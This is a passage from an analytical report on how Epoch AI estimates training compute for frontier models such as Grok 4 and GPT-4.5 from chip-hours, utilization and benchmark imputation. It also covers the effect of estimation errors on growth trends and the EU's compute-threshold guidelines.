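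Epoch's later writing supports the hardware-time estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. The middle of Epoch's earlier ranges for chip-time and rental price gives a cost of about $390 million. The article also uses a figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but even that would buy enough H100-hours for 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, twice the imputed figure. The hardware evidence is indirect, but it deserves more weight here than the test scores.

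Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from a developer's remark about cost instead of benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per H100-hour, $40 million buys 20 million hours, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. Epoch's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, because the total cost, the hourly price and the utilization are all uncertain.

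### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts it as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP. An operation count was impossible at launch, since xAI had disclosed neither the parameter count nor the training data, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* points out. Musk did give a ratio: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." He didn't name the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which had about 100,000 H100s. *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives 200,000.

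Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so ten times as much compute would be 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need 88 days for that. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is about 50% higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 135 days on 100,000 H100s or 67 days on 200,000. For this estimate, Epoch cites the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Those statements are imprecise enough to be consistent with either total.

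For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours. It started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's statements are "often vague". A 2026 summary by Epoch AI gives the model's training compute as about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, these figures imply a utilization of:

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (246 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) = 0.57

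That is above Epoch's usual range of 30–50%. Patel and Nishball reported that AI labs were achieving at most 40% in FP16 on H100s in very large runs. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch's explanation of the chip-hours does not account for the difference, because it covers neither utilization nor number format. Training in FP8 could explain it, since the implied speed is only 29% of the H100's FP8 peak, and Patel and Nishball reported rates of up to 35% in that format. But this is a guess about xAI's methods, and the difference could also come from rounding or from separate derivations of the two figures.

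The discrepancy probably began with Grok 3. If Epoch scaled up Grok 3's chip-time to get 246 million hours for Grok 4, then Grok 3 took fewer hours than that, and a training compute of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies a utilization above 53%. Epoch may have lowered its estimate for Grok 3 in the meantime. Its figures for Grok 4's electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) and cost ($490 million) can't resolve the discrepancy, because Epoch calculated both from the same chip-hours.

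Even rough hardware figures can rule out some claims. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The newsletter Interconnects noted that xAI's slide had no labels on its vertical axis and cautioned against treating it as precise. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* made a much larger claim, that Grok 4's training as a whole took over ten times as much processing power as the previous version's. Ten times Epoch's figure for Grok 3 would be 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On 200,000 H100s, that would take more than a year even at 35% of the FP8 peak, but xAI released Grok 4 only five months after Grok 3.

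### Why reinforcement learning needs its own rate

Reinforcement learning makes a utilization of 57% harder to believe, because the model spends much of this stage generating text. In pretraining, a chip can read a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, but in generation it has to read the parameters again for every new token, because each token depends on the one before. If the chip generates a single answer at a time using 16-bit numbers, it performs 2 FLOP for every two bytes it reads, or one FLOP per byte, while a V100 can perform 139 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte.

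Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s generating 20 tokens per second with a dense trillion-parameter model would use less than 5% of their arithmetic capacity. Developers can raise that share by generating many answers at once, so that each read of the model's parameters serves all of them. But the chips must also reread stored results for each answer's earlier tokens, and those reads aren't shared across answers in the same way.

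A run with a large reinforcement learning stage therefore needs at least two rates:

training compute = peak FLOP/s × (pretraining chip-time × its utilization + reinforcement learning chip-time × its utilization)

If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and half into pretraining at 40%, the average would be 25% and the total 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Epoch's estimate. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ with the same split, pretraining would have had to run at 104% of the BF16 peak. The even split is only an illustration, but the estimate depends on a number that outsiders don't have.

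The correction is easy when developers publish figures for each stage. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report a utilization of 21% for EngGPT2's pretraining, 14% for training on longer texts and 8% for a further stage called mid-training. Adding the stages gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Applying 21% throughout would give 5.9 × 10²², only slightly more, because pretraining took about 94% of the chip-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also shows a lower rate on longer texts, with utilization falling from 21% to a median of 13.7% in mid-training. Beam's reinforcement learning took more chip-time than its pretraining, so an estimate that used a single rate could be badly wrong.

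Benchmark imputation doesn't fill this gap. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation changes how benchmark scores relate to training compute. It also declined to impute Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute, because training methods had improved since the reference models were released and the estimate would have been too high. This leaves the least evidence for the newest models. In 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though companies may have done larger runs without disclosing enough to estimate them.

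### How confident to be

Epoch AI grades the certainty of its database entries using 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31 (1.5 orders of magnitude). Each entry gets a single grade for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the most uncertain of the three, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade indicates.

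Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate because the chips and the training time come from second-hand reports. Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4 between 6.8 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper limit is ten times what 25,000 A100s could do in 95 days at their 16-bit peak. An interval this wide makes sense only as an allowance for the leak being wrong. Inflection's remark gives some reason to think the leak was right, so "Likely" seems a fairer grade.

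For GPT-4.5, the sampled inputs give a 90% interval of a factor of 2.2 either way, which would count as "Confident". But Epoch's rules typically assign "Speculative" to estimates that rest on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time. This is reasonable, because sampling can't show whether the ranges are right. The fourfold gap between the hardware and benchmark figures suggests "Likely" here too.

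The 2025 list, which uses older labels, marks both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B as "High-precision". Giving them the same label is hard to defend, because Meta published its model's parameter and token counts, while Musk gave Grok 3's compute as a multiple of an earlier model's, which Epoch also had to estimate. Grok 3 belongs with GPT-4.5 under "Likely". Grok 4 does too, because its estimated compute falls by more than half under a reasonable assumption about reinforcement learning, even before allowing for error in the 246 million chip-hours.

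## What the method contributes to Epoch's datasets and trends

Epoch AI's estimates go into its AI Models dataset, which covers more than 3,700 models. The dataset's main use is to measure how fast training compute is growing. A trend across many models can be reliable despite some kinds of error that would make a single estimate nearly useless.

### How an entry gets its compute figure

If a developer reports training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it counts operations if it knows enough about the model and the data, and uses the hardware-time method if it doesn't. If neither method is possible, it imputes compute from benchmark results. When hardware utilization isn't reported for a hardware-time estimate, Epoch assumes the utilization rate of comparable models from the same period.

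The dataset has fields for the estimation method and its inputs, according to the field list on DataHub, which hosts a copy. The field "Training compute estimation method" gives the method. The inputs are in "Training hardware", "Hardware quantity", "Training time (hours)", "Training chip-hours" and "Numerical format", and utilization has separate fields for MFU and HFU.

Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives the basis of each compute estimate, so it shows how much the estimates for the largest models depend on each method.

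| Basis of the estimate | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Operation count | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware-time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok 2, Grok 3 |
| Hardware details and test scores combined | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| Training cost | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large |
| Comparison with another model's compute | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
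| Benchmark imputation | 7 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| No figure, but probably above 10²⁵ | 8 | o1, Sora |

Of the 25 figures, 3 come from the hardware-time method alone, 2 rely on it partly, and 2 convert a training cost into chip-time. These 7 figures (28%) include the largest on the list, for Grok 3.

Epoch has since revised some of these numbers. A later Epoch table, which runs to September 2025, lowers Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and raises GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both new figures fit the hardware evidence better. At the median chip-time of 185 million H100-hours, GPT-4.5's implied utilization rises from 10% to 32%. Grok 3 would need 102 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, instead of 135. These two models and Grok 4 are the three largest in the table, and the best available evidence for all three is about chips and training time.

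### Growth since 2018

The hardware-time formula can also show where growth in training compute comes from. Epoch AI took the models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. For each input to the formula, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time, which gives a constant annual growth rate. It then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to estimate the uncertainty.

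| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Product of the three, model by model | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93 | |
| Training compute as recorded | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

The shares come from logarithms, because growth rates multiply and only their logarithms add up. For the number of chips:

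ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.525 ÷ 1.294 = 41%

Using more chips contributed the most to the growth in training compute, followed by longer training runs and then faster chips. This order depends little on how many models Epoch includes, although the share from using more chips rises to 48% among the five largest models.

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.65×, well below 4.27×, because some data is missing. Epoch knows the chip type for some models, the number of chips for others and the training time for still others, so each rate describes a somewhat different set of models. For the product series, Epoch used only models with all three inputs, multiplied the inputs for each model and fitted a trend to the results.

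That series grows almost exactly as fast as recorded training compute, but the match is limited evidence for the method because the two aren't fully independent. If Epoch had estimated every model's compute from hardware at a utilization of 0.4, each compute figure would be 0.4 times the product of the other inputs, and the two series would grow at the same rate whatever the true utilization was. The comparison tests the method only for models like Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute figure comes from parameters and tokens.

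Epoch's analysis doesn't separate these groups, so some of the agreement is circular. A stricter version would drop every entry whose compute estimate came from hardware. For a similar reason, Epoch already recommends that anyone studying how test scores depend on compute leave out models whose compute it inferred from test scores.

The test is also weak. Utilization is compute divided by the product of the other three inputs, so any gap between the two growth rates means that utilization is changing over time. Epoch found no significant gap, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7 for the difference in annual growth factors. If recorded compute grows 4.17× a year, that interval is consistent with utilization falling by as much as about 14% a year or rising by as much as about 11%.

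Epoch looked at utilization directly but had figures for only 22 models. Among these, utilization rose 1.1× a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of the growth in compute. Epoch left it out of the decomposition because the sample was small and the effect slight. That is fair for a breakdown of past growth, but a rise of 1.1× a year doubles utilization in a little over seven years, for example from 20% to 40%. The rise also can't continue for long, since going from 40% to 75%, about the most that Sevilla and colleagues thought likely even on a single GPU, would take less than seven years.

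### What errors do to a trend

Random errors matter surprisingly little. For a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute, the standard error of the slope is:

s ÷ (√n × d)

Here s is the typical error in the logarithm of each estimate, n is the number of models, and d is the standard deviation of their release dates. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over eight years, so d is 2.3 years, and compute truly grows 4.2× a year, or about 100,000× over the period. If the typical estimate is wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, s is log₁₀ 3 = 0.48 and the standard error is 0.021 orders of magnitude a year. Counting only these errors, the 90% interval for the growth rate is 3.9× to 4.5× a year.

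Even a large revision to one model's compute estimate has little effect on the measured growth rate. Raising the estimate for the newest of the 100 models by a factor of 3.3, as Epoch did with GPT-4.5, would increase the growth rate by about 1%.

If every estimate is off by the same factor, the slope doesn't change. For example, if every figure were double the true value, the line would just reach any given level about six months early.

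Drift in utilization is more damaging. Suppose Epoch estimated every model's compute from hardware and assumed 40% utilization, while true utilization rose 1.1× a year. Compute growth of 4.2× a year would then appear as 3.8×. If average utilization instead halved over five years, growth that appeared to be 5.0× a year would really be 4.4×. A fall is plausible, given the low utilization of recent mixture-of-experts models and the growing role of reinforcement learning. Adding more models doesn't reduce the error, because it is the same for every model released at the same time. Estimates based on counting operations don't depend on utilization, so including more of them in a trend reduces the problem.

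In an analysis of 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI writes, "We assume our estimates are unbiased", and says that noise does not seriously affect the findings. The arithmetic above supports the claim about noise, but the assumption of no bias is harder to check. The same page gives growth of 4.4× a year in its headline and 4.7× in its results (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), so the choice of figure matters about as much as the random error.

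Missing models can also bias the trend. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023 but has compute figures for only 44 of them. If developers become more secretive about their largest runs, the trend will look slower than it is.

This may already be happening. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. But Grok 4, still the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, dates from July 2025. Another year of 5× growth would have produced a model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either a company has trained one without disclosing enough for an estimate, or growth at the frontier has slowed. A trend based on published models can't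 show which.

### Cost and duration

Chip-time is useful even without converting it to FLOP. In a 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 45 frontier models and found that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. When a developer reports chip-hours, the hardware cost is the number of chip-hours times the cost per hour. Epoch needs peak speed and utilization only when it has an operation count but no chip-hours. *Trends in AI* now reports faster growth in training costs, at 3.5× a year.

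Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at publication. This is a little slower than the 1.53× in the decomposition, which starts in 2018 and includes other kinds of models.

Epoch expects the growth in training time to end, because a very long run commits a developer to old chips and old methods. It assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together these improve at a continuous rate of ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year. For a run with a fixed end date, starting a day later loses one day of training but makes all the remaining days about 1.40 ÷ 365, or 0.4%, more productive. The delay is worth it as long as the run is longer than:

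1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

If the current trend continues, the longest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch's interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

Epoch also uses the formula to forecast how many models will pass a given level of compute. It starts with the largest training run of each year, which it calculates from investment in chips, computing speed per dollar and training time. In 2025 it projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

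### One model and one threshold

An error in one model's estimate can put that model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and errors in other models' estimates can't cancel it out. Six of the 25 figures on the 2025 list lie between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nine of the models would fall below the threshold if their figures were double the true values, although one of those figures, for Inflection-2, comes from the developer. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are under the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

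The 2025 list puts Inflection-2.5's training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch's later table puts it at 8.0 × 10²⁴, close to the 40% of GPT-4's compute that Inflection reported. A 20% change would not be noticeable in a growth trend, but this one moves the model below the list's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

### The EU's version of the formula

For developers, a classification like this now has legal consequences. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate training compute. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The hardware-based approach uses Epoch's formula:

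C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilization. If a developer used several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The alternative approach counts operations based on the model's architecture.

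Developers may use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The 30% margin is far stricter than Epoch's best confidence grade, which allows a factor of 3.

The stricter standard is reasonable because developers can measure what Epoch has to assume. They know how many chips they used and when, and their training software records the speed. For Beam, an estimate that had been three times too high came within 9% of the operation count when it was based on such records. Developers need the right total rather than an independent check, so the circularity of MFU doesn't matter here.

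The Commission had to guess the utilization when it worked through examples from public information. One example is an image model with a billion parameters and 200,000 reported hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the formula gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just above the threshold for general-purpose models. Assuming 40% instead lowers the estimate to 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is just below the threshold.

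The guidelines also define which compute counts. Developers don't have to include operations that chips repeat to save memory, so hardware-based estimates should use MFU, which excludes them. If a developer uses HFU instead, the true figure could be 25% below the reported one, which is still within the margin but leaves little room for other errors. To decide whether a model carries systemic risk, developers must also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples they discarded. Epoch's figures may leave out this compute, so the official total for a model could be higher than Epoch's.

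Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based approach for regulation, the reverse of Epoch's order of preference. The approach works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's architecture or the size of its dataset. Cloud companies could also help verify the number of chips and the hours. However, chip-time doesn't show which technique used which operations. If a GPU runs several processes at once, its utilization can't be divided among them, so a developer might need separate hardware for work that doesn't count toward the total. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques from the definition of training compute, but the Commission's guidelines exclude several, including the training of auxiliary models that score another model's answers.
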